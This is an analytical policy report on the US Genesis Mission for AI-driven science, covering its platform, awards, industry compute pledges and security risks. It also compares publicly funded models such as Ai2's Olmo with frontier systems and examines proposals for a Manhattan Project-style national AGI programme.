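President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the main federal programme on AI for science, by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The department gives scientists access to AI models, computing power and research data, in the hope of speeding up discoveries. A year after the launch, it had selected nearly 300 projects, and companies had pledged the government about $2.5 billion in resources, mostly computing and software. Under Operation Warp Speed, by contrast, the government paid companies billions of dollars for vaccines. The Genesis Mission does not aim to build frontier AI, although one of its initiatives is producing an open model for scientific work.

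### The platform and its deadlines

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research and innovation within a decade, according to its *Genesis Mission* website. That requires compound growth of about 7.2% a year. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission and used to run research at IBM. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, he told a supercomputing audience in November 2026 that the country spends $1 trillion a year on research and development and that he wanted to double what it gets for the money.

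There is no agreed way to measure this. Counts of papers and patents can rise without the science getting better, especially once AI can help write them. Gil and the laboratory directors who spoke with him avoided tying success to a single result. That is reasonable for research on dozens of subjects, but it will make the mission hard to judge in ten years. The Exascale Computing Project was easier to judge because anyone could check whether it had produced an exaflop.

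The main tool is an online platform that connects the department's 17 national laboratories, which have about 40,000 scientists, according to El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026). Users sign in once with their institution's account and choose an AI model through a "Model Access Gateway" without buying it themselves. They can then connect the model to laboratory datasets and simulation software. For instance, a materials scientist might have an AI agent search old experimental results, propose an alloy and set up a simulation of it on a laboratory supercomputer.

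The White House's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), gave the Energy Secretary 60 days, until 23 January 2026, to send the White House a list of scientific challenges for the mission (NEI Magazine, *Trump launches Genesis AI science drive*). The Energy Department published 26 challenges on 12 February, according to the University of Washington's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026). The order did not require publication by the January deadline, so the department may have sent the list on time. By July there were 33 challenges, including faster design of weapons components and the use of AI agents to search decades of space data.

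The most important deadline was 21 August, day 270, by which the secretary had to "seek to demonstrate" that the platform could operate for at least one challenge. The department showed it at a summit in Washington on 22 July, a month early. But FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes several delays and false starts, after which the audience watched a recorded video. Some attendees were disappointed. The director of the Savannah River laboratory, whose staff had helped with the platform's data, said they looked forward to using it "as it emerges".

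The department probably did enough to satisfy the loosely worded requirement, though a video is weak evidence that scientists could already rely on the platform. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the department met the other deadlines, which were for inventories of computers and data, a plan for adding outside datasets, and a review of robotic laboratories.

### How companies take part

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Meta was the most obvious absence. Such memoranda normally record an intention to work together and do not oblige anyone to spend money. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), some signatories already had projects with the laboratories,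 while others had only expressed interest.

The Genesis Mission Consortium followed on 9 February 2026. TechWerx runs it as a "partnership intermediary", an outside body that helps an agency find and manage partners, and the research institute RTI International operates TechWerx. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the consortium the jobs of matching partners, publicising funding, executing agreements and tracking projects. Members lead working groups on four subjects:

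- developing and validating AI models
- combining data and setting standards for it
- supercomputing and cloud infrastructure
- robotics and automation

By July 2026 the consortium had 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations, alongside all 17 laboratories and five nuclear weapons plants and sites. The department was starting to bring in universities. In November, Gil said around 70 organisations were participating, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

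The consortium is much looser than SEMATECH and closer to the defence supplier pools, which have outside managers. Its working groups could start doing real joint research if members agree on how to test scientific models or share data. But rival AI developers can belong without revealing anything about how they train their models, which may be why so many joined.

The department distributes its own money mainly through a $293 million competition it opened in March 2026. Small teams could apply for first-phase awards, and larger teams for longer second-phase projects. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that large teams had to include an industry partner, while small teams were only encouraged to find one.

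More than 5,000 applications arrived, from over 800 institutions by the count in Everglade's *The Genesis Mission*, a grant consultancy's guide. In July the department chose 278, or about one in 18. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) gives this breakdown:

| Type of institution | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
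|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 278 | 342 |

Companies are the largest group of participants but lead only 7% of the projects. Most of them are therefore helping a university or laboratory with its research, much as the department intended when it required the larger teams to have partners.

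Most of the July awards were small. The department had allocated about $250 million by then, and the largest project, on building and running nuclear plants more cheaply, was worth $60 million over three years. If the total includes that project, the other 277 share about $190 million, or less than $700,000 each on average. That is enough to pay a few researchers but not to train anything like a frontier model.

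On 8 October the Department of Energy announced 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million, about $13 million each, and six more first-phase projects. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer model of its experimental fusion reactor. Fermilab will use AI to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold, and a team at the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold for training AI models. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects, one more than the combined total from the two announcements.

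The $159 million and $250 million total $409 million, well over the $293 million the department offered in March. The department may have found more money, or it may be counting funds that Congress has yet to provide for later years. MeriTalk reports that teams usually keep their inventions and the government gets the right to use them, which is also the normal arrangement under the Bayh-Dole Act.

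### Pledges of computing power

At the July summit, the Department of Energy (2026) said consortium members had committed more than $800 million. The total covered computing resources and credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding. The department did not say how much of that was cash.

In October the White House announced $2.4 billion from 11 companies, which MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* itemises:

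| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion, over five years |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic | $150 million |
| Google | $150 million |
| AMP | $100 million |
| Emerald AI | $100 million |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to $50 million, over three years |
| Armada | $50 million |
| Crusoe | $50 million |
| Micron | $50 million |

These pledges are computing credits and software tools, not cash, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. The White House did not divide the total between credits and tools, or explain how the companies had valued them. It also gave no delivery period, although Nvidia and Amazon announced their own. Amazon's offer is the clearest. Researchers propose projects, and those selected receive credits towards cloud computing under existing contracts. Nvidia's $1 billion is for universities,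 quantum computing and cloud companies that serve the government, but Lilly (2026) notes in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* that the company has not itemised it.

The July and October totals almost certainly overlap. If they were separate, they would add up to at least $3.2 billion, but in November FedScoop put industry's commitments at $2.5 billion, and MeriTalk gave the same figure for the mission's partners. About $700 million seems to be in both totals. Philanthropic organisations, which FedScoop's figure for industry would leave out, could have given some of the July money, but they would explain the gap only if they had given most of it. The safest estimate is $2.5 billion.

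Even that figure may overstate what the companies are giving up. A company may spend much less than $100 million to provide model access that would normally sell for that amount. But when customers are queuing for computing power, the company could sell each hour it donates, which gives it a reason to delay donating it. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* reported that it was unclear how the companies would reserve capacity for scientists while demand and prices were so high.

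National Compute, a platform that pools capacity from laboratory clusters and cloud providers, is also offering researchers $100 million in computing credits, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Researchers can buy only what a task needs, reserve large blocks, or connect their own machines. National Compute wants to assemble 2 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, nearly 100 times what Frontier draws, and says it has reserved 750 megawatts. No company of that name is among the 11 donors. The article also puts the contributions of OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD at over $1 billion, while the White House list puts them at $850 million, so the article's other figures need confirmation.

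The federal total is larger. In July the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) presented commitments from agencies across the government, including NASA. An agency can make such a commitment by redirecting money it already has, so the total may not all be new funding. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee recommended capping funding for Genesis work in three of the department's offices at about $468 million, and by late November Congress had not passed a budget for the fiscal year that began in October. Gil told FedScoop that funding was limiting what the mission could achieve.

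### Does any of it aim at frontier AI?

The October awards are for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI in general. The official phrase "self-improving" models needs more explanation, because in discussions of AI risk it usually means AI systems that help build more capable successors.

The consortium comes from Section 50404 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. According to ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*, Congress provided $150 million, available until 30 September 2026, to prepare the laboratories' data for AI and begin "seed efforts" on self-improving models for science and engineering. Eleven days before Trump's order, the Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) asked companies and researchers how a public-private consortium should do this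 work. The request offered no funding. The department planned to make the models available to government, universities and companies through the cloud.

CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* interprets "self-improving" as a loop between models and experiments. A model suggests an experiment, a laboratory runs it or simulates it on a supercomputer, and the result becomes training data for the next version. The model would get better at predicting how an alloy behaves because it had been trained on data from more alloys, without needing to redesign its own training. The law's wording allows more than this, but $150 million for all the section's purposes, including the data work, would not fund much competition with the leading companies.

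The department has since invested in a Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, to develop such models for science. ModCon is separate from the consortium that TechWerx runs. Gil described ModCon and the American Science Cloud, which hosts the models and data, as sources of the technology and datasets that Genesis needs, in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*. A team drawn from all 17 laboratories is also assembling a shared library of models and agents. The department's *Models Team Fact Sheet* says that the team works closely with American industry and builds on its advances in AI. In other words, the companies supply the general-purpose models, and the laboratories adapt them or build specialised ones.

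The project closest to training a general model is Genesis-Science-1, which the department and Arcee AI, an American start-up, announced in July 2026. The model will be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Arcee AI will find the computing power, prepare the training data and train the model (Arcee AI, 2026). Laboratory scientists will supply materials, define realistic tasks and judge the results. A typical task might start with an old simulation program, a half-finished series of runs and conflicting log files. The model would have to determine which results were reliable, fix what had failed and leave a record that a scientist could check.

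Contributors of text and code for the early stages of training had until 14 August to apply and, if selected, until 28 August to deliver. The department promised them early access and credit in the technical report. It expects to open new application rounds every three months.

Arcee has some experience with large models. According to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*, Arcee's largest model has 400 billion parameters, though its "mixture of experts" design uses only some of them for each word fragment. Genesis-Science-1's subjects are scientific programming, simulation, materials and energy, and the department's descriptions give no size or computing budget for it. It could be very useful to a laboratory even if it is far from the best general model. Unusually for a government project, neither Arcee nor the department will be able to stop people from running or modifying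 the model once its weights are public.

No part of the Genesis Mission announced so far sets out to train a frontier general model. This is partly a choice, because the pledges are large enough to pay for one in principle. Suppose that companies valued all $2.4 billion at $3 an hour for a standard AI chip of 2023 or 2024. That would buy 800 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would provide

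8 × 10⁸ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. In practice the donors will spread their credits over several years and many projects, and part of the total is software. They would also have little reason to donate computing power for a government model that competed with their own.

At an event in April, Gil acknowledged the government's shortage of AI supercomputing (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). In February he had described the partnership with companies such as Google, OpenAI and Nvidia as a way to "mobilize the entire capacity of capital, innovation, and scientific and engineering expertise" (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*). He was arguing for better access to the frontier companies' systems, which a government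 laboratory can get far sooner than it could build its own.

### Whether Genesis displaces other research

Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, was trying to renew a federal grant when officials told him in January 2026 that the programme was ending. He then applied successfully to Genesis, because his laboratory already used AI to design genomes. Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, reports his case alongside the thousands of other grants the administration has ended or frozen. Isaacs was lucky to work in a field where he used AI, since a biologist with an equally good project that did not need it would have had nothing to offer Genesis.

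Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the $293 million competition but worried about the rest of the budget. For fiscal year 2027, the administration had asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. He pointed out that the foundation had supported research behind today's AI for decades, and that future advances might come from mathematicians, biologists or cognitive scientists. The foundation told Liu that its work and the Energy Department's were complementary, which is true but barely addresses the proposed cut. Congress makes the final decision, though, and in January 2026 it largely reversed the administration's earlier science cuts.

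A more specific accusation is that Gil's office has taken money from other energy research to pay for Genesis. Gil disputed such reports in a November interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The Isaacs case does not contradict him, since Riddle does not say which agency had funded the lost grant. But the department is operating at the previous year's funding levels until at least 11 December, so it could usually have spent the money for Genesis on other science. Congress may have wanted some of this shift in spending, since Gil said in April that it had given the mission "fantastic support". Whether it wanted all of it would depend on which budget lines paid for the awards.

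The donated credits do not solve this problem. They can cover a laboratory's computing bill, but they cannot pay a graduate student or buy a microscope, so a researcher who lost an ordinary grant would still need cash to employ anyone to use the credits.

### Laboratory data and donated products

The CSIS analysis was written before the order, when the American Science Cloud was only a proposal, and its main concern was security. Classified nuclear systems are on closed networks, but much of the surrounding research is not. Every company or university that joins gives an intruder another way in. Some will have weaker defences than the laboratories, so a spy who wanted data from a nuclear laboratory might find it easier to steal a partner's cloud password.

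CSIS also warns that if an AI company's valuable models run close to nuclear research, American officials could mistake an attempt to steal the models for reconnaissance of the weapons programme and retaliate much more strongly. The threat of retaliation might deter some thieves, but such a mistake could turn commercial espionage into a military crisis. CSIS recommends strict checks on who can join the cloud and advises the laboratories to keep the most sensitive data to themselves.

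The order requires the platform to meet federal rules on classification, cybersecurity and supply chains (Federal Register, 2025). For Genesis-Science-1, the department reviews laboratory material before releasing it to the project, and the model will not have blanket access to the department's systems. These are sensible precautions. The single sign-on is more of a compromise, because it lets the department check every user in one place but relies on each partner institution to protect its own accounts, which was what worried CSIS.

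The donations also risk making scientists dependent on the donors, most of which are giving away their own products. Lilly argues that Nvidia's pledge will lead the next generation of American scientists to build their work on Nvidia's hardware and software. Scientists who write programs for one company's chips may need months to adapt them to another's, and by then the free credits may have run out.

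In December 2025 the department promised that products made for Genesis would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should run on different makers' chips. There is some evidence that the department is serious about this. The training environments for Genesis-Science-1 may include both CUDA and HIP, the programming systems of Nvidia and AMD. The platform offers a choice of AI models, and the department's exascale machines already use processors from AMD and Intel. The open-weight programme also reduces dependence on AI developers, because a laboratory that holds the weights can keep one version for years without relying on a company's online service.

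But the promise covers only what the department and its partners produce. The 297 teams can still choose whichever product is free and already works, and since about 40% of the October pledges come from Nvidia, many will presumably choose Nvidia's. The department could reduce the risk by requiring larger teams to show that their software runs on at least two kinds of chip before they receive more money. That would slow some projects, and the teams would probably complain.

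## Language models trained with public research money

The Genesis Mission mostly adapts AI models that companies have already trained. A few other American programmes have used public research money to help train general language models, and they are the most direct test so far of whether research agencies could develop frontier AI. The largest award went to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit founded in 2014 by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. The published estimate of Grok 4's training compute is nearly 6,000 times the compute used to train the largest model in Ai2's newest language family, released in November 2026.

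### The Allen Institute award

In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $75 million for Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a five-year project to which Nvidia would add $77 million. "Multimodal" models handle images or video as well as text. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models* describes Nvidia's share as technology, resources and expertise, so cash probably makes up about half of the total. The total works out at roughly $30 million a year.

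NSF's money comes from a programme for research infrastructure that is too big for an ordinary grant and too small to be a national facility. The award is a cooperative agreement, so NSF expects to be substantially involved, but Ai2 trains the models with help from researchers at four universities. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the project's own computers began operating in May 2026. They use Nvidia's B300 chips, and Ai2 runs them with a company called Cirrascale.

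Ai2 calls its models "fully open". Most open-weight developers publish only the finished weights, while Ai2 also publishes the training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The releases listed on Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page include Molmo 2, which interprets video, and a set of coding agents. The most important is Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, users can trace the models back to their training data.

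Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, three months after the award and almost six months before the new computers started up, so it must have trained the models on other machines. It had also been releasing Olmo models since early 2024, largely with money from Paul Allen's estate. Ai2 would therefore probably have produced much of the first year's output without the award. Models trained on the new computers will be better evidence of what the public money added.

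Ai2 was still working on Olmo 3's successor in late 2026. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes Ai2's new training software as one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports the developers' tests on up to 512 B300 chips, with models of up to 1.2 trillion parameters and, in one short experiment, 2.38 trillion. These were software tests, and Ai2 announced no new flagship model between August and late November. On 30 November it released Olmicro, five small models for researchers with modest computers.

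### Shared computers and the Trillion Parameter Consortium

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing power and has no model of its own. NSF started it as a pilot in January 2024 with about ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Researchers apply for time on a government supercomputer or for cloud computing credits, then train their own models and publish their own results. By 2025 the pilot had supported several hundred projects. Each received a small share of the computing, and no large general model seems to have come out of the pilot. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, but NSF ran the pilot on far less. In September 2025 NSF invited proposals for a centre to run a long-term version.

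Argonne National Laboratory and its partners launched the Trillion Parameter Consortium in 2023 and named it after the size of model they wanted for science. Its members are laboratories, universities and companies in several countries, and Ai2 was one of the founders. The members compare methods for preparing data and for training and testing models. Each member uses its own machines and money, so the consortium has no central budget that could pay for a very large training run.

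Argonne's staff train the laboratory's own models, called AuroraGPT, on its exascale supercomputer, Aurora. They planned to start with 7 billion parameters and work up to 70 billion and beyond. They first had to get the training software to run well on Intel's chips, since most AI developers write for Nvidia's. Argonne's researchers have published methods for testing models as scientific assistants, but the laboratory does not seem to have released a model that outsiders widely use. The consortium does not seem to have produced a trillion-parameter model by late 2026 either. A company does the training in the Energy Department's newer project, Genesis-Science-1.

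### The gap in compute

Training compute (C) can be estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction takes about four.

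Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* gives both numbers for the largest of the five models. It has 2.7 billion parameters and trained on 5.27 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.7 × 10⁹) × (5.27 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The hardware gives a rough check. Training took about a week on 128 chips, which implies about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. That is plausible for a B300, since Tao and colleagues measured 0.86 × 10¹⁵ in their much larger 1.2-trillion-parameter test. The published estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and

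(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (8.5 × 10²²) ≈ 5,900.

This exaggerates the gap between Ai2 and the frontier, because Ai2 made Olmicro small on purpose. The larger Olmo 3 model is a fairer comparison. Training its 32 billion parameters on roughly 5.5 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 500 times less than Grok 4.

The next Olmo could narrow the gap somewhat. If Ai2 ran 512 chips for three months at the speed of that test, it could do about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as it used for Olmo 3. At that rate, it would need 36 years to match the number used for Grok 4.

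More chips would shorten that, but the award could not pay for enough. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed for the Genesis pledges, Grok 4's training compute would cost about $1 billion. The entire $152 million award would buy about a seventh of that and leave nothing for salaries. Ai2 estimates that, in some cases, exploratory work takes up 82% of a training effort. If that share applied here, the final run would get less than 3% of Grok 4's compute.

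### What the ratio leaves out

The 6ND rule covers the stages in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Data Phoenix reports that Ai2 trained one version of Olmo 3.1, a December 2025 update, this way for another 21 days on 224 chips. That is about five times as many chip-hours as the largest Olmicro's entire training, though probably on slower chips. The model gained over 5 points on a set of competition maths problems and over 20 on an instruction-following test. The rule would count none of this reinforcement learning for Olmo, whereas the Grok 4 estimate probably includes a large amount of it. Dividing one figure by the other therefore overstates the difference in text-prediction training.

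Better data and algorithms can also make up for less compute. Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 released in March 2026, has a new design that in some cases let it match earlier models with about half the training data. But private companies make such improvements too and usually keep them secret, and they can also read everything Ai2 publishes. The compute ratio could therefore understate the companies' lead as easily as overstate it.

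A model's total parameter count can also be misleading. The new Olmo software is for mixture-of-experts models, a design Arcee also uses. In an example from Tao and colleagues, a layer has 128 sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses four of them (about 3%). For such a model, N in the rule should be the number of parameters each token uses. A trillion-parameter model of this kind may therefore cost much less to train than one of the same size that uses every parameter for each token.

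Test scores rise more slowly than compute, so 5,900 times the compute does not make a model 5,900 times as good. The largest Olmicro used about 83 times as much compute as the smallest, but its average score on Ai2's tests was about twice as high (56.5 against 27.4).

### Scores against other models

Ai2 tested its image and video model Molmo 3 against leading closed models in December 2026. Enter.co's *Molmo 3, la IA que supera a Gemini y GPT-6* reports that the 8-billion-parameter version judged distances in a three-dimensional scene accurately enough 76% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored below 60%. Molmo 3 also led by about 18 percentage points at working out which way surfaces faced. Gemini did better at matching points between images and on some tests of outlining objects.

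These are good results for such a small model. But Ai2 ran the tests itself and had built 11 datasets to teach Molmo these skills, and Molmo 3 was slightly worse than its predecessor on long videos. A small public project can apparently beat the frontier companies at a narrow task it trains for. That is useful to people building robots, but it is little evidence of general ability.

The most recent language scores compare Olmicro with 37 other open base models, meaning models not yet trained to follow instructions. Olmicro scored 56.5, about the same as SmolLM3 3B (56.7), a model of similar size that trained on more than twice as many tokens. Among the models whose training compute Ai2 could estimate, only Falcon-H1 scored higher with similar compute. Ai2 therefore seems to train models of this size about as efficiently as anyone. The comparison included no closed frontier models because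 their developers do not release the base versions.

Olmo 3 is a year old, so its launch scores cannot show how it compares with GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, by a member of the Olmo team, called the larger version the best base model of its size at the time, but acknowledged that the Olmo 3 models "aren't huge".

Ai2 also builds some of its systems on models that others have trained. Its *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a research agent with 4 billion parameters that was trained entirely in simulated search environments. According to Head Topics' Japanese article *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場*, the agent rivals models about 100 times larger at research tasks. Ai2 started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The agent's own training was cheap partly because Alibaba had already paid for the underlying model.

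### Too little money, or a different purpose?

This record could mean that public programmes cannot reach the frontier on such budgets. Ai2's own board chair, Bill Hilf, broadly agrees. When chief executive Ali Farhadi left in March 2026 to work on larger models, Hilf told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Farhadi soon joined Microsoft, as did Hanna Hajishirzi, who helped lead both Olmo and the NSF project. GeekWire later counted at least ten former Ai2 people there, including the core of the Olmo team. Five of the 11 people who wrote the October report on the training software did the work while at Ai2 but had apparently left by the time it came out.

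Ai2's other funding has also become less certain. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that Ai2's main backer, a foundation created under Allen's instructions, would start funding individual proposals and would probably favour practical uses of AI over building models. The foundation replied that Ai2's mission had not changed and that its own plans were still being developed. The NSF award continues, but it pays for one project, and Ai2's other supporters may lose interest in building models.

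Alternatively, the award may never have been meant to produce a frontier model. NSF's announcement says that building powerful models has become too expensive for university laboratories, and presents the project as a way for scientists to keep studying and using them. *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, a copy of the award's summary, promises well-documented models, training for early-career researchers and eventually a free or low-cost service, none of which requires outperforming OpenAI.

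There is good evidence that the openness is useful. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers retrained the smaller Olmo 3 model from scratch on Google's own chips. They could check their results against Ai2's because Ai2 had published its data, settings and training logs. Ai2 says that outside researchers have used its releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge, and to trace where a model's reasoning ability came from. Tracing the source of that ability depends on the training data and checkpoints, so it would be hard for a researcher with access only to a company's online service.

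Training people is a more doubtful benefit. The country still has the valuable experience of the researchers who moved to Microsoft, but a public programme that trains staff for frontier companies also helps those companies stay ahead of the programme.

However, the sponsors presented the project as more than a research tool. NSF said the investment would help the United States produce "the leading open models". GeekWire noted that Ai2 had presented earlier Olmo models mainly as scientific tools but was also promoting Olmo 3 for commercial use. Judged by the goal of producing leading open models, the project has fallen behind. In September 2026 an institute in Abu Dhabi released K2 Horizon, a family of models that, like Olmo, comes with its training data, code and checkpoints. According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, the largest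 has 375 billion parameters, nearly 12 times as many as the largest Olmo 3.

NSF seems to have funded a good scientific instrument but described it too grandly. The award is weak evidence about whether a public programme with a frontier-sized budget could build a frontier model, because no American agency has funded such a programme. More money would buy the chips, but Ai2's loss of researchers suggests that the programme would also have to compete for staff.

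A frontier version of the project would also have to give up some of the openness that makes Ai2's work valuable. As with Genesis-Science-1, nobody can take back an Olmo model once its weights are public, but that matters little for models this far behind the frontier. If the government paid for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, it would probably want to keep the weights secret, and university researchers would again be unable to inspect the system they were studying.

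## Proposals for a national project to build artificial general intelligence

No American agency has yet funded AI development at the scale of the frontier. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a federal advisory body, recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. A 2025 estimate was based on such a project costing about $244 billion a year for three years, or $732 billion in total. Four companies planned to spend almost that much in 2026 alone, so the case for a national project now depends on what the government could add besides money.

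### What the Commission asked for

The Commission listed this proposal first among its recommendations. It called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. It also recommended broad authority, with funding, to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating" for AI equipment and services. DX is the higher of two priority levels that the government can attach to its orders, and suppliers must fill DX orders before any others.

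Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, reproduced the text in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* and pointed out that the proposal contained nothing more. The report is nearly 800 pages long and discusses AI competition with China in detail, but as far as he could tell it did not mention AGI or a Manhattan Project anywhere else. He suspected that some of its writers had inserted the idea to see how people would react.

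Ball asked why the Commission thought large general models would decide a war, since many of the military uses it described, such as autonomous drones, do not need them. He also asked who would lead the project, whether the government would merge the companies, who would choose between their technical approaches, and whether their foreign employees could take part. At the time, the government was trying to break up Google, the largest owner of AI computing power.

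Some of his doubts look weaker now. He wondered whether anyone would need data centres costing $100 billion, and companies have since committed far more than that to building them. But the government would still have to answer his questions about organisation before it could draft the contracts.

### How the Manhattan Project used companies

The Army directed the Manhattan Project from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, but companies built and ran most of it. DuPont built and operated the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that produced plutonium. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs. The government owned the plants and paid the contractors' costs, usually plus a fee, which for DuPont was one dollar. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end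 of 1945. More than 80% of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, and about 4% to Los Alamos.

A national AI project would probably spend most of its money on data centres and power, and much less on researchers. Its use of contractors would be familiar to the government, since contractors still run most of the Energy Department's laboratories.

Unlike DuPont, which had no atomic business to protect in 1942, AI developers have customers, investors and competing products. Groves also knew what he was trying to build. Physicists could estimate how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needed, and a test in July 1945 showed that the plutonium design worked. Nobody has an equally clear test for AGI, so a national project could use substitute milestones, as DARPA did with its driverless vehicle.

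Secrecy would also be harder. Harris and Harris, who advise on AI and national security, report in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that every expert they asked agreed that a large AI project could not hide its energy use. A stolen AI model is more useful than a stolen bomb design, because the thief can run it without first building a plutonium plant.

Ball's more basic objection is that AGI may not be like a weapon. He thinks it may be more like electricity or the computer, which armies use for almost everything but do not consider weapons, and a Manhattan Project for electricity would have been strange.

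As a model for a national AGI project, the Apollo programme avoids the problem of secrecy, because NASA worked in public with thousands of contractors. But Apollo also had a target that anyone could check, which was to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them back before 1970.

### How much computing the money would buy

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) calculates the largest training run that a national project could manage. Berg and Ho work with Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of the country's gross domestic product (GDP) a year, which would be about $122 billion today. NASA's budget during Apollo peaked at 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion today. Berg and Ho assumed that the government would spend the larger amount every year for three years.

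| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Annual budget | $244 billion |
| Share of the budget spent on hardware | 0.8 |
| Three years of purchases, with chips improving by 30% a year for the same money | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 |
| Computing speed per dollar in 2025 | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a second |
| Length of the training run | 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds |
| Share of the chips' theoretical speed achieved | 0.4 |
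| Gain from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 2 |

The first three rows give the equivalent of about $779 billion of 2025 hardware. At the speed in the fourth row, this could theoretically do 1.7 × 10²² operations a second, about as much as 17 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The other three rows turn that speed into a total:

1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

That is about 240 times the published estimate for Grok 4. Berg and Ho describe it as about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, but their figures give a ratio of about 5,700. They thought a project on this scale would put training about two years ahead of the existing trend.

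Berg and Ho also tried a second method, which assumes that Nvidia's sales keep growing as they had been and that the government gathers most of the country's AI chips into one project. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which they say could do 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. The table's assumptions instead give about 1.9 × 10²⁹, close to the 2 × 10²⁹ in their main conclusion.

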